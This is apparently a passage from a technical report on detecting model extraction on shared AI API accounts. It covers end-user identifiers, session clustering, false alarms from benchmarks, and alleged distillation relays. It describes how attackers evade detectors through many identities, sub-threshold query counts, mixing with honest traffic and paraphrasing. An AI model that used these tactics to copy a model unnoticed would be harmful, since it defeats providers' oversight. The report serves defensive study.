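These guarantees fail if an honest account differs persistently from the accounts that supplied the past scores. For example, if its users' interests put it at p = 0.05 every week, the product grows by a factor of 1.78 each week and passes 100 in the eighth week without any attack. Ranking each week's score against the account's own past scores would avoid this, but it would slow detection. With half a year of weekly scores, an alarm would take six or seven weeks even if every new score was the highest on record.

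Alternatively, the provider can treat every kind of honest account as a possible P₀. Khilar notes that the detection time then depends on the honest distribution closest to the attack. If some honest customers behave exactly as an attacker would, D is zero and waiting doesn't help.

### Benchmarks, labels and translations

Some benign traffic resembles model extraction. Anthropic identified distillation campaigns partly by the volume, structure and focus of their prompts. A company that tests, labels or translates in bulk also sends many prompts, builds them from a template and keeps to one subject.

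Benchmarking is the clearest example of benign use that resembles extraction, because the tester sends a long list of questions and saves every answer. Benchmark runs triggered one of Khilar's monitors about as often as distillation did. *Destillationsvorwurf gegen einen API-Kunden* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports a possible real case. In November 2026, an anonymous poster on Hacker News wrote that Anthropic had accused the poster's company of distillation and given it 24 hours to prove otherwise. The poster said that the company trained no models, and suspected that the accusation was triggered by the automated tests it runs whenever it changes its AI settings. Nobody has verified the poster's claims, and Anthropic had not commented publicly when Cornelißen wrote.

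Labelling produces a similar pattern. A retailer might ask a model whether each of 200,000 customer reviews is positive or negative, and store the reviews with the answers. An attacker copying the model's judgement of reviews would collect the same kind of pairs. *Shift Parallelism* (2025), a paper on running language models efficiently, gives sentiment analysis of stored text as an example of batch work, in which thousands to millions of requests can arrive at once. One benign user's batch could fill a 1,500-query window on a shared account, with no other traffic to dilute it.

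Bulk translation follows the same pattern. A manufacturer translating its manuals sends thousands of passages under one instruction and keeps the results, which are also what someone would need to train a translation model. In all three cases, honest work may differ from extraction only in how the answers are used later, which the provider can't see from the queries.

Khilar proves a limit on detection for groups of accounts, and the same argument applies to single accounts. If a fraction π of honest accounts send queries with the same distribution as an attack, a detector that flags at most a fraction α of honest accounts can catch at most α/π of those attacks, whatever statistic it uses. For example, if 2% of honest accounts run bulk jobs that match an attack and the provider allows false alarms on 0.3% of honest accounts, the detector can catch at most 15% of such attacks.

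### Checks before acting

A reviewer can look for evidence that the detector didn't use. If the queries look like a benchmark, the reviewer can check their timing and whether they repeat. A company testing its software tends to send the same questions after every change, while an attacker usually gains more from new ones. Repetition doesn't rule out an attack, though, because some attackers want several answers to the same question. For labelling or translation, the reviewer can check whether the texts plausibly come from the customer's own business, such as reviews of products it sells.

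The account holder can supply more evidence. Cornelißen recommends that companies log the volume and purpose of their requests and which process sent them, and notes that a test program's version history can also help. A history that goes back months before the alert would be hard to invent within a day. The holder of a shared account may need time to find out which employee or customer sent the queries, so honest companies with poor records could miss a 24-hour deadline.

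A leaked key is another explanation to rule out early. Several forum commenters suggested this, and Cornelißen advises an accused company to check whether the usage fits its operations and to replace its keys. If the suspicious queries stop when the old key stops working, and no internal process has failed, theft becomes more likely. If they continue under the new key, the sender probably has legitimate access, unless the new key has leaked too.

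The reviewer should also ask what the customer does with the answers. According to Cornelißen, Anthropic's usage policy forbids using them to train any AI model without permission, even one that doesn't compete with Anthropic's. The retailer would comply if it only counted positive reviews, but might break the rules if it trained a small classifier on the labels. In that case, it may be more appropriate to discuss the terms with the retailer than to treat the training as evidence of an attempt to copy the model.

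If each of these checks takes half an hour, one reviewer would need about four and a half weeks to get through the 359 alerts in the earlier example. Khilar still advises human review before any enforcement, which is especially important for shared accounts because a mistaken ban affects everyone on them.

Separate keys for production, testing and benchmarks, which Cornelißen also recommends, would shorten the investigation by showing which part of the business sent the unusual queries. But a key's label doesn't prove how the key is used. An employee with access to the benchmark key could run an extraction script through it, and the script's queries would look like ordinary benchmark traffic.

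## Using end-user identifiers to find the sender

The account holder often knows who sent each query, even when the provider doesn't. The tutoring company, for example, can use its pupils' logins to attach an end-user identifier to every request it sends the provider.

### How a label reaches the provider

OpenAI's label is an optional field called `safety_identifier`. The account holder fills it with a string that is unique to each user and stays the same across requests. OpenAI advises making this string by hashing the username or email address, which turns it into a code that is hard to reverse. For visitors who haven't logged in, the holder can send a session ID, which identifies a single visit. The field replaces an older one called `user`, according to OpenAI's *How to Incorporate a Safety Identifier*.

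Anthropic has two equivalents. Anthropic's *Create a Message* describes the simpler one, an optional field called `metadata.user_id` that Anthropic may use to help detect abuse. The newer one, still in beta, is a user profile. The holder registers each customer once, then sends the profile's ID with that customer's requests. Anthropic's *Create User Profile* lists optional details, including the customer's country, sign-up date, and hashed name and email address. The profile also records whether the customer is an individual user of the holder's product or a company to which the holder resells access to Claude.

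The provider still sees only a code, so the account holder must keep its own records to connect that code to a person. Anthropic's *API Safeguards Tools* therefore advises holders to store an ID with each call. If the provider reports a suspicious code to the tutoring company, the company can then look up the pupil.

Some holders reach providers through a gateway, a service that offers many companies' models through one interface. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* explains that its gateway copies the holder's label into the field each provider uses, and keeps the label if it redirects a request to another provider. For embedding models, however, Vercel passes labels only to OpenAI, and the holder has to put them in a different field.

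OpenRouter, another gateway, combines the holder's label with other information into a hashed identity and never forwards the original label. A provider that received the tutoring company's traffic both directly and through OpenRouter would therefore see two labels for the same pupil. According to OpenRouter's *User Tracking*, all requests from a holder that sends no label share one identity at the provider, and a block triggered by one end user can affect the whole account.

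OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks* describes a similar rule. When OpenAI detects suspicious cybersecurity activity, it may suspend only the affected user if the organisation sends end-user labels, but it may suspend the whole organisation if it sends none. The rule isn't about model extraction, but it gives account holders a reason to send labels that could also help detect it.

### The gain from correct labels

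Suppose 20 people share an account and each has sent 75 of the account's latest 1,500 queries. If one of them sends only attack queries, those make up 5% of this 1,500-query window. Without labels, the MMD detector caught 59.0% of such windows across all fourteen of Liu and colleagues' dataset pairs, and 74.4% across the five pairs they used to test window length.

Correct labels let the provider score each person separately, so the attacker's 75 queries are no longer mixed with benign ones. On the five pairs, the detector caught nearly all attack-only windows at every length tested. The shortest windows had 100 queries, so the detector's performance on 75 is unknown. At this attacker's share, the provider would have 100 attack queries after the account had sent 2,000. At 300 queries a day, this would take less than two days longer than filling the 1,500-query window.

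The detector also caught nearly all windows in which a quarter of the queries were attacks, even when the windows held just 100 queries. This matters because queries with the same user label can still mix attacks with ordinary work. The tenth employee at the mapping firm sends 200 work photographs a day as well as the script's 800 pictures, so a correct label would raise the share of attack queries from 8% to 80%, which is high enough to make detection much easier.

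Scoring each user separately takes more tests, so there are more chances of a false alarm. With 20 users, the provider must cut the false-alarm rate to about 0.05% per user to keep the rate for the account at 1%. Even with this stricter threshold, if the attacker sends 5% of the account's queries, the simple detector that averages suspicion scores needs only 21 attack queries to reach 90% detection. The attacker would send that many by the time the account had sent about 420 queries. Without identifiers, the earlier calculation required 5,207 queries from the account, including 260 attack queries.

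Labels also help the provider deal with differences between honest users, which a longer window can't remove. The table uses the earlier example, in which an attacker's typical score rises by five times the normal spread between users. In both columns, the provider accepts false alarms on 1% of honest accounts.

| Users on the account | Detection from the pooled score | Detection with correct labels |
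|---|---|---|
| 2 | 89% | 99% |
| 5 | 46% | 98% |
| 10 | 23% | 97% |
| 25 | 9% | 95% |
| 100 | 3% | 90% |

These rates assume that the provider has many queries from each user and that honest users' scores are independent and follow a bell curve. The last row is the least certain because it requires a threshold that only one honest user in 10,000 exceeds, and real users may have extreme scores more often than a bell curve predicts. The provider would need data from tens of thousands of honest users to check this.

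Nobody appears to have measured this gain on a real shared account, and Liu and colleagues leave account-aware monitoring to future work. Labels also can't expose an attack whose queries look normal, such as SeqKD in the earlier benchmark.

### Who writes the label

The calculations above apply to an honest holder with one bad user, as long as the holder's server writes the labels. A pupil who copies the model through the tutoring app never handles the label, so they can't change it. The label can stay out of the user's control even when their device connects directly to the provider. For live conversations, OpenAI lets the holder's server create a temporary secret for the device and attach the label to it in advance.

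End-user identifiers can be missing or misleading even when the account holder is honest. OpenAI's identifiers don't carry over from one interface to another, so a company that adds them to its text requests but forgets its image requests leaves the image requests unlabelled. Two people who share a login will also appear as one person.

The mapping firm has a more serious problem, even if its managers are honest, because its employees all have the API key and can send requests directly to the API with any label. The tenth employee could put a colleague's label on the script's pictures. To prevent this, the firm could keep the key on a server that adds the label from each employee's login.

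A thief with a stolen key can also write any label, but a careful key holder might notice. If the tutoring company labels every request, a request with no label, or with a label that matches no pupil, probably didn't come from its server. The provider can see when a label is missing, but only the company can check whether a label matches a pupil. A thief who had also obtained real labels could avoid both checks.

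#### A user with many identities

An attacker can also open new identities. If the provider needs 21 queries to detect an attack under one label, an attacker could stop at 20 and sign up again. Collecting 3,000 answers this way would take 150 identities, and 100,000 would take 5,000. Whether that is practical depends on what the account holder checks at sign-up. An attacker might use a script to register thousands of email addresses with an app that makes no other checks, but would struggle to supply thousands of credit cards. OpenAI suggests that holders require a login and says that asking for a credit card or ID card reduces the risk further. It also expects holders to stop blocked users from opening new accounts. Session IDs offer much less protection, because a visitor who hasn't logged in may get a new one by starting another visit.

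Attackers can similarly evade detection by using multiple accounts. Zhang and colleagues found that attackers who adapted to their SEAT detector needed 3.8 to 16 times as many accounts, according to Liu and colleagues' summary. Those attacks were on image classifiers, and the increase could be very different for someone opening identities inside an app.

The provider can respond by grouping the labels again, for example by age. Suppose the attack makes up 5% of the account's queries and comes entirely from identities less than a week old, while honest newcomers send another 5%. In a window of queries from new identities alone, the attacker's share is 50%. The sign-up date in Anthropic's user profiles would allow this grouping while revealing little about each person. An attacker could avoid it by opening identities months in advance, but this takes planning and gives the account holder time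 to notice a batch of unused identities.

#### One label for everyone

Some account holders may send the same label for all their users. A developer could do this accidentally by copying OpenAI's sample code without changing its example label, `user_123456`. The provider then cannot use the label to separate these users' traffic, and might wrongly conclude that it all comes from one person.

The volume of questions can reveal that an account holder has mistakenly given many users the same label. If 20,000 pupils share a label and each ask five questions a day, that label will carry 100,000 questions a day across all school subjects. No individual could type that many, but one person's program might send them, so the provider would have to ask the account holder whether the label is shared. The holder has good reason to fix the mistake, because blocking the label would cut off every pupil.

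#### A holder who invents users

If the account holder is the attacker, it can invent as many users as it likes. It could put a new identifier on every query, so that none has enough traffic to test. User profiles don't prevent this, because the holder supplies their details and "Anthropic does not verify them", according to Anthropic's *User Profiles*.

The provider should therefore keep scoring the whole account as well as each label. If nearly all the account's queries belong to the attack, the pooled score will be high however the holder labels them. In the ten-user example with correct labels, splitting the 1% false-alarm allowance equally between the two tests would lower detection only from 97% to about 96%. The provider also shouldn't clear an account with a suspicious pooled score just because each of its labels looks normal.

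A dishonest account holder with real customers is harder to catch because it can mix its extraction queries with theirs and spread the attack over invented users. To the provider, this looks just like an honest holder with a bad user who keeps opening new identities. The holder can respond to each warning by claiming to have removed the culprit. If the attack resumes under new identifiers every time, the provider has reason to doubt the holder, but a persistent user could cause the same pattern.

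Evidence from the end customers would help tell these cases apart. Anthropic's interface lets an account holder create a link that sends a customer to a Verification Portal. An invented customer couldn't pass a check that required an identity document, although a determined holder might recruit real people to complete it.

### Keys, addresses and session records

The provider has other ways to separate users, some of which don't rely on what the holder writes in each request.

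| Record | What it adds | Main limit | Privacy cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate keys | Sorts queries by person, if everyone has a key | People can lend or steal keys | Lets the employer track each person's use |
| Separate projects | Sorts queries by team or product | Several people may share a project | Reveals how the business divides its work |
| Network addresses | Shows use from an unfamiliar place | Colleagues in an office may share an address | Can reveal where someone lives or works |
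| Session records | Groups the queries from one visit, even without a login | One person may have many sessions | Reveals a person's interests and daily routine |

Separate keys are the most useful of these for the mapping firm, because an employee could hide behind a colleague only by using that colleague's key. Large cloud services can offer more controls. Anthropic offers a version of Claude's platform to customers of Amazon's cloud division, AWS. According to AWS, Amazon's access controls replace Anthropic's system of adding users to workspaces on this version. These controls can give each employee separate credentials. Account holders can also tag workspaces, and AWS uses the tags in its access rules and cost reports. A tag might quickly show which department had an unexplained rise in use, but not which employee caused it.

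Network addresses are more useful against outsiders. OpenAI tells customers of GPT-6 Cyber, its model for security work, to list the permitted addresses before sending any requests. Addresses don't help the provider tell the tutoring company's pupils apart, because all their requests come from the company's server. The company could record each pupil's own address, but pupils at the same school may share one, and the record could show when a child was at home.

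Session IDs help when the account holder's application has no logins. They keep a visitor's queries together and in order, so the provider can look for a script that works through a list. A session ID reveals less about a person than a permanent user ID because the provider can't easily link one visit to the next, but this also makes a slow attack harder to detect.

Hashing email addresses doesn't fully protect end users' privacy. Microsoft's website-analytics tool, Clarity, stores only hashed user IDs, but a site owner can still find a person's sessions by entering their email address, which Microsoft says Clarity hashes and checks for a match. A provider with a list of email addresses could identify end users from plain hashes in the same way. The tutoring company could prevent this by using random internal IDs or by adding a secret value to each address before hashing it, but the provider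 then couldn't recognise a pupil who attacked the model through two different apps.

The provider must also decide how long to keep the queries behind each label. *GPT-6 Astra*, a guide to OpenAI's model of that name, says that OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and keeps none for approved customers with zero data retention. An attacker who sent three queries a day under one label would leave only 90 in a 30-day log. The provider could delete the text and keep a running suspicion score, which is all the sequential tests in the previous section need from earlier weeks. The score reveals less than the queries do, but an investigator would have no old queries to check if it later raised an alarm.

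Customers with zero data retention pose a harder problem. OpenAI applies extra cybersecurity checks to their individual requests. These checks make sense for requests that are dangerous in themselves, but a single extraction query rarely looks unusual.

Checking identity documents intrudes on privacy the most. Anthropic requires some Claude users to verify a government ID through Persona, according to Forrester's *Anthropic's Claude Rolls Out End-User Identity Verification*. Requiring this of every pupil would make new identities harder to obtain, but it would mean collecting documents from thousands of children to find one attacker. The check would also establish only who opened an account, and someone else could still use the login.

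## Separating users when requests carry no identifier

When requests from a shared account carry no identifier, the provider can try to sort them into groups that seem to come from the same person, then score each group for signs of extraction. Nobody appears to have tested this on an attack inside a shared account, so the evidence comes from research on similar tasks with film ratings, social media and chatbot conversations.

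### From requests to presumed users

The procedure has five steps:

1. Split the account's traffic into sessions, such as single conversations.
2. Describe each session by its topic, writing style, timing and client software (the program that sent the requests).
3. Group sessions with similar descriptions, and treat each group as one presumed user.
4. Score each group with an extraction detector.
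5. Divide the account's false-alarm allowance by the number of groups, as with labelled users.

Chat applications usually send the earlier conversation along with each new message, which lets the provider link the messages. A script that sends unrelated questions doesn't provide this link, so the provider has to rely on pauses between requests. *What's in a Session* (2010), a study of about 1,000 home internet users over two months, found that a simple time limit was inadequate for splitting even one person's browsing into sessions. On a shared key, pauses are also harder to detect because colleagues' requests fill them.

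Timing is more useful for picking out scripts. Many scripts wait for an answer, pause briefly and send the next question, so each request follows the previous answer after a fairly steady delay. In *Fingerprinting the Dispatchers behind Distributed Model Extraction*, Khilar (2026) uses this regularity to count the workers, or copies of a program, behind a set of keys. If the keys together send two requests a second, and each worker takes four seconds to get an answer and pause, there must be eight workers. The same calculation could apply to scripted traffic on one key, but it counts programs rather than people.

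*Inference-Layer Security* (2026) suggests that request timing and prompt variety might also differ between a distiller and a heavy honest user. It sets the average gap between requests in a distillation session to about three seconds, with a standard deviation of eight, compared with 12 seconds and a standard deviation of 45 for the honest user. The distiller's prompts vary much less, but both have a similar number of sessions a day. These figures are the paper's settings rather than measurements of real attackers.

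For the third step, the provider must decide how similar two sessions have to be to join the same group. It could tune this cutoff on accounts whose holders send end-user identifiers, since these show which sessions come from the same user.

### Twenty sessions from one office

Suppose five employees of an insurance office share an API key for a language model. In one day, each has four sessions of five queries, so the provider receives 100 queries across 20 sessions.

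| Sessions | Sender | Topic | Style | Timing | Client software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | Claims handler | Letters to customers | Full, polite sentences | Irregular | Chat window |
| 5–8 | Lawyer | Contract clauses | Long pasted passages | Irregular | Chat window |
| 9–12 | Marketing manager | Advertisements | Notes without capitals | Mostly evenings | Chat window |
| 13–16 | Programmer | Computer code | Error messages | Short bursts | Python program |
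| 17–18 | Analyst | School mathematics | Fixed template | Every few seconds | Python program |
| 19–20 | Analyst | Programming exercises | Another template | Every few seconds | Python program |

All 20 of the analyst's queries are part of an attempt to copy the model. As in the earlier calculations, the suspicion scores of honest queries average 0, with a standard deviation of σ. The analyst's queries average 0.8σ. The table below gives each group's expected score in standard errors above 0, with thresholds that falsely flag 1% of honest accounts.

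| Grouping | Attack queries in the group | Expected score | Threshold | Chance of detection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No grouping | 20 of 100 | 1.60 | 2.33 | 23% |
| Five correct groups | 20 of 20 | 3.58 | 2.88 | 76% |
| Analyst split in two | 10 of 10, twice | 2.53 each | 2.94 | 57% |
| Analyst merged with the programmer | 20 of 40 | 2.53 | 2.81 | 39% |

A provider that groups requests mainly by topic could mistake the analyst for two people, one interested in mathematics and one in programming. A provider that gives more weight to client software could merge the analyst with the programmer. Either mistake lowers a group's expected score below its threshold, but only merging makes the provider more likely to miss the attack than to detect it.

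Splitting the attacker's requests into two groups does less damage than merging them with another user's, because the provider gets two chances to detect the attack. Each group raises an alarm only about 34% of the time, but at least one does 57% of the time. If only the mathematics group raised an alarm, however, the provider might clear the programming exercises. Merging gives the provider only one chance, and an alarm would put the programmer under suspicion too.

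Splitting one person's sessions can even help detection if that person also does honest work. At the mapping firm, grouping perfectly by person would combine the tenth employee's script with their honest work, making the group 80% attack traffic. Separating the two would give a group that is all attack traffic. The provider would therefore detect attacks better if it grouped sessions by activity, though this makes it harder to tell how many people are involved.

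Using the same features to group sessions and to score them can also cause false alarms. Suppose all 20 sessions were honest, but the grouping put the four highest-scoring ones together. Their average score would be about 2.66, close to the threshold of 2.88, purely because of how the provider grouped them. Many honest accounts would then cross the threshold by chance. The provider could avoid this by grouping on features that the detector ignores, or by running the whole procedure on benign shared accounts and setting the threshold from the results.

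### Shared film and television accounts

Zhang, Fawaz and colleagues (2012), in *Guess Who Rated This Movie*, tried to separate two people who rate films from one account. They described each film by a short list of numbers and assumed that a person's rating was a weighted sum of those numbers plus a constant. If each film's numbers and rating are plotted together as a point, each person's points lie close to a different flat surface. Finding these surfaces is called subspace clustering.

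Their most successful method overall starts by assigning the films to two users at random. It fits a set of weights to each user's ratings, reassigns every film to the user whose weights predict its rating better, and repeats.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on 272 real two-person households and on 300 artificial accounts, each combining two Netflix users. To check whether chance could explain the results, they also split single users' films at random and ran the method on those. For 41% of the real households and 88% of the artificial pairs, the method separated the two users better than it separated 95% of the random splits.

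The gap between 41% and 88% suggests that tests may overstate how well the method works when they assemble shared accounts from unrelated people. Members of a household may have similar tastes, and the method did worst when users were alike. Colleagues on the same project could be hard to separate for the same reason. Other differences probably contributed to the gap too, since the Netflix users had each rated at least 500 films.

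Zhang and colleagues separately tested whether they could tell if an account had one user or two. A random shared account scored higher than a random single-user account 77% of the time in the household data and 98% of the time in the Netflix data. The Netflix result probably overstates how well the test works, because they built the artificial pairs from accounts their own methods had already classified as having one user.

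Simple clustering by film type and rating separated the members of a household about as well as the subspace method. But one such method, spectral clustering, did worse than guessing at telling shared accounts from single-user ones. A similar method might split the analyst's queries by subject as readily as it would separate the queries of two employees.

The number of users on an account was hard to estimate even with a lot of data. Among 54,390 Netflix accounts with more than 500 ratings, one method labelled about 17,600 as shared and a more cautious method labelled 4,072, and nobody knew the true number. A provider with the same uncertainty wouldn't know how many groups to divide an account's requests into. If it tried several numbers and kept the most alarming result, it would need a stricter threshold.

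Queries don't come with ratings, so subspace clustering can't be applied to them directly, but partial grouping might work. Even in households where the method did little better than guessing overall, it could assign a few films to individual members with high confidence. A provider could likewise group only the sessions that clearly belong together.

*Parallel Split-Join Networks for Shared-account Cross-domain Sequential Recommendations* (2019) describes later methods for television and streaming accounts. One groups similar channels, and another assumes that different people use the account at different times. The second could separate a nighttime script from daytime staff, but not two colleagues who work the same hours.

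### Noticing an unfamiliar user

A provider may not need to separate every user if it can recognise sessions in which someone behaves unlike an ordinary user. *Is Somebody Watching Your Facebook Newsfeed?* (Wu, Chou and colleagues, 2013) tested this with 112 paid participants, who each browsed their own account, an acquaintance's and a stranger's for 30 minutes at a time. Owners liked and commented on posts more often, while intruders spent more time looking for older information and left fewer traces.

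After cleaning their data, Wu and colleagues had 278 sessions, which they described by 139 features such as the number of likes and the time spent on each kind of page. Their classifier correctly labeled more than 80% of sessions after two minutes, more than 90% after seven, and 93.5% after 25. At 25 minutes, it wrongly flagged 5% of owners.

This classifier learns how owners in general differ from intruders, not each owner's habits, so it works on a new account. A provider could similarly train one classifier on extraction sessions and ordinary work, without profiling each employee. With a 5% error rate, however, the classifier would flag at least one of the insurance office's 16 honest sessions on about 56% of days if errors were independent. Wu and colleagues intended an alarm to trigger a secret question or a closer check, which is more suitable than a ban. On a shared account, though,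 the attacker may know the password and the answers to any secret questions.

The Facebook experiment also had clear session boundaries and one person in each session. Verde, Ateniese and colleagues (2014), in *No NAT'd User left Behind*, worked with mixed traffic from a city's wireless network, where more than 1,000 people at a time shared two internet addresses. Using records of when and where devices connected, but not the content, they recognised particular smartphone users with precision and recall above 90%, after training a classifier on each target's own traffic. The provider has no labelled sample of the analyst's requests, and an account holder who could supply one could probably label future requests too.

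*You Are Not My Teammate* (2026), a paper on misuse of online-game accounts, reports that behaviour profiles from the same account differed by at most 3.293, while profiles from different accounts differed by at least 4.489. However, the profiles from the same account covered overlapping sets of matches, which would make them similar in any case. The approach also assumes that an account normally has one player.

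### Recognising people from their prompts

Recent studies of prompts are closer to the provider's task. For *PromptPrint*, Patel, Narayan and Patel (2026) collected 20 English prompts from each of 1,034 presumed users of a public chatbot. Given labelled examples from every candidate user, their best system correctly identified who wrote a new prompt 64.2% of the time. The accuracy of a simpler system that used only word choice fell from 76.9% with 100 candidates to 62.3% with all 1,034.

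Recognition was much weaker when the author might not be on the list. At a threshold that let 1% of outsiders' prompts match someone on the list, the word-choice system accepted only 16.6% of genuine prompts. That figure is for single prompts, and a session with several prompts would give the system more text to compare. Ten measures of writing style, such as sentence length and punctuation, identified the author only 24.9% of the time, partly because people write differently when asking about code than when asking about facts.

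Both studies of prompts have doubtful user labels. Patel and colleagues treated each hashed IP address as one user and argue that errors in these labels made their task harder, but the labels could also have made it easier. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), which used a later release of the same data, warns that these addresses don't reliably identify individuals, and found many prompts that use identical templates for tasks such as translation. Patel and colleagues kept the users with the most prompts, so some of their successes may come from recognising a template rather than a person.

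*Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?* (Pham, Sheils and colleagues, 2026) tested grouping conversations by user without a list of known users. The researchers imagined a privacy service that removes names and addresses before forwarding conversations, and tried to regroup the conversations each user had written. They used one dataset of chats with coding assistants and another of general chatbot conversations. They computed an embedding of each conversation and grouped nearby ones with standard clustering methods.

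They measured success with BCubed F, which combines two averages. Precision is the share of a conversation's group that really comes from its author, and recall is the share of the author's conversations that are in that group. If P and R are the averages over all conversations,

$$F = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

The clustering methods scored about 0.45 to 0.6 on the coding conversations and 0.4 to 0.5 on the general ones, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 for naive groupings such as putting every conversation in its own group. In the insurance office, either mistaken grouping can hide the attack, even though merging the analyst with the programmer scores 0.89 and splitting the analyst scores 0.95. A grouping that scored 0.5 would contain many more mistakes.

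Users might be easier to separate in an office than in these datasets because an office has far fewer of them, and the provider may also have timing and client information that the privacy service removes. But colleagues share subjects and templates, which could make them harder to tell apart. Pham and colleagues also removed most near-identical conversations because many came from automated programs, so we can learn little about scripted extraction from their results.

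### Scripts and imitation

A script may be easy to recognise by its template, but the template carries little of its author's personal style. So two employees who run the same script could look like one person, and one employee who uses a mathematics script, a programming script and a chat window could look like three people.

An attacker can also reword the prompts. When Patel and colleagues used another model to paraphrase prompts, their system's accuracy fell from 64.2% to 42.9%. Pham and colleagues found that rewriting made little difference, but they counted a user as identified if they linked even one of that user's conversations correctly, and the rewriting left the subject largely intact. Requests may therefore still be linkable by subject after an attacker disguises their writing style.

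Copying colleagues' prompts is a more serious threat because it could make the provider suspect the wrong person. If the analyst put the extraction questions inside the lawyer's usual contract template, the provider could group them with the lawyer's work. Wu and colleagues argue that imitation makes a Facebook intruder less harmful because it leaves less time to look for the information they want. This applies to extraction only when the analyst sends the lawyer's actual questions and so gets answers about contracts. An analyst who copies only the wording can still ask about mathematics.

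### A group of sessions and a named person

Even a correct group shows only that its sessions are similar. They might come from one person, a shared project or two people using the same program. In Khilar's tests, a legitimate company that spread its work over several keys looked just like an extraction campaign. Identifying the sender also requires a link to a person, such as a login record, and evidence that this person was using the login at the time.

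Prompts occasionally contain enough personal detail to link them to one user. In *From Weak Cues to Real Identities* (2026), an AI agent examined 1,916 anonymised ChatGPT sessions from at most 12 users. It combined clues about location, work and publications with public career histories, and correctly named one user. The study had no record of who wrote each session, so this result doesn't show how often the method would name the wrong person. A script full of mathematics problems would contain far fewer clues.

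Anthropic attributed a distillation campaign to the Chinese company MiniMax, but not to any individual employee, citing request metadata and technical infrastructure. It says it also checked the campaign's timing against MiniMax's public product plans.

The privacy objection is that the provider must profile honest users to clear them. To find the analyst, it would record the other four employees' interests, writing habits and working hours, perhaps without their knowledge. Patel and colleagues warn that ordinary prompts can be used for surveillance in this way. The profiles could also be used to find the employees' accounts outside work, since *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) shows that language models can link pseudonymous accounts to one another and to real people.

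The provider already holds the prompts, and if one of five users is an attacker, clearing the other four individually is better for them than banning everyone. But investigating the group may expose its members to the account's owner or to each other. *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026), an interview study of shared chatbot accounts, describes some accounts that a company pays for and its employees use, and others where near-strangers split the cost. Sending suspicious sessions to the person who pays could reveal an innocent user's private questions.

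A less intrusive approach is to start with a few sessions a reviewer already finds suspicious and search for others like them. In an earlier experiment on attacks across many accounts, Khilar began with 30% of the attacking accounts and recovered 96% to 100% of them by looking for similar queries. That test assumed the provider knew the size of the attack, and nobody appears to have repeated it on sessions within one account. In the insurance office, a reviewer who noticed the mathematics sessions could use their timing to find the programming exercises, without working out which other sessions belonged to the lawyer.

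## Resellers and relays that carry many people's requests

In the insurance office, tracing the mathematics problems to the analyst would identify the attacker, because the analyst both wrote the questions and kept the answers. But when requests pass through a reseller or relay, the organisation that copies the model may not have written any of them. A relay forwards its own customers' requests to another provider's model, so its accounts carry requests from unrelated people.

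Most of the public evidence about relays comes from Anthropic, which competes with the companies it accuses. Outsiders can't check most of its findings, and those companies have said little in reply.

### Several organisations on the same accounts

Anthropic doesn't offer Claude commercially in China. In February 2026, Anthropic reported that Chinese laboratories get around this through proxy services, which resell access through large networks of fraudulent accounts. One network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed distillation requests with those of unrelated customers to make the distillation harder to detect. The networks spread their traffic over Anthropic's interface and other companies' cloud platforms, and they replace each account that Anthropic bans.

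The unrelated customers' requests hide the extraction queries, as the nine colleagues' requests do at the mapping firm, but here the operator controls how the requests are mixed. If each of 20,000 accounts carries 100 customer requests a day and the operator adds five extraction queries a day to each, the attacker's share stays below 5% on every account, but the network collects 100,000 answers a day. At a similar share, the tenth employee at the mapping firm would need about 207 days to collect that many.

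Anthropic attributed more than 16 million exchanges, made through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, to three Chinese laboratories: DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax. Babu's *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*, a Reuters report, says none of the three immediately responded to requests for comment.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) describes a larger case. Anthropic says operators affiliated with the Chinese technology company Alibaba made over 151 million exchanges with Claude between May and July 2026. They used two main pools of fraudulent accounts. When Anthropic banned the first, which had nearly 5,000 accounts, they quickly moved their traffic to the second. Some of the accounts also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes phones and its own language models.

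An investigator who found Alibaba's prompts on one of these accounts therefore couldn't assume that Alibaba had sent the rest. Attributing every exchange on the account to Alibaba would overstate its campaign and hide the other campaigns. Alibaba had not responded to a request for comment on an earlier version of the accusation when Chen and Zhang (2026) published *Anthropic's 'distillation' claims against Chinese firm lack substance* in the Chinese state-run newspaper *Global Times* in June.

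A small reseller can create the same confusion on a single account. While investigating biological research, Anthropic found an account that served more than a dozen unrelated customers. Together they exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude in a few days. One of them spent about an hour drafting a grant application for research on poxviruses. A score for the whole account would have revealed almost nothing about that customer.

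### Customers who thought they were using another model

Moonshot makes the Kimi language models. According to Anthropic, Moonshot forwarded almost 300,000 of its customers' requests to Claude over ten days, most of them to Opus models, and showed the customers Claude's answers in place of Kimi's. The requests went through 5,380 fraudulent accounts, or about six requests per account per day. Moonshot also saved at least some of the exchanges and used them to train its own models.

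The customers wrote these requests for their own purposes. One customer, an engineer building an internal system for a large state-owned company, entered internal code and working login credentials from several Chinese firms. Anthropic says it doesn't know whether Moonshot told its customers that it was sending their requests elsewhere.

According to Anthropic, DeepSeek's relay was more selective. It checked incoming requests for signs of other companies' programming tools, such as Claude Code, and forwarded requests from some of the people who used them. Xiaomi answered its customers with its own model, saved the conversations, and later replayed them to Claude to produce training data. Anthropic counted more than 400,000 such requests through over 1,500 accounts in 20 days.

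A laboratory can also collect answers without sending requests itself. Anthropic says that SenseTime, another Chinese company, bought transcripts from data vendors. The transcripts came from services that gave people access to Claude, logged their conversations and sold them. MiniMax allegedly set up a proxy service through a shell company. The service offered only Anthropic's and OpenAI's models, which Anthropic takes as evidence that MiniMax wanted to collect the conversations.

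| Arrangement | Who writes the requests | Who gets the answers | Example alleged by Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed proxy network | A laboratory and unrelated customers | Each sender | The network of over 20,000 accounts |
| Live relay | The laboratory's customers | The customers, while the laboratory keeps copies | Moonshot and DeepSeek |
| Replay | The laboratory's customers, at an earlier time | The laboratory | Xiaomi |
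| Sale of transcripts | Another service's customers | The customers, and later the buyer | SenseTime |

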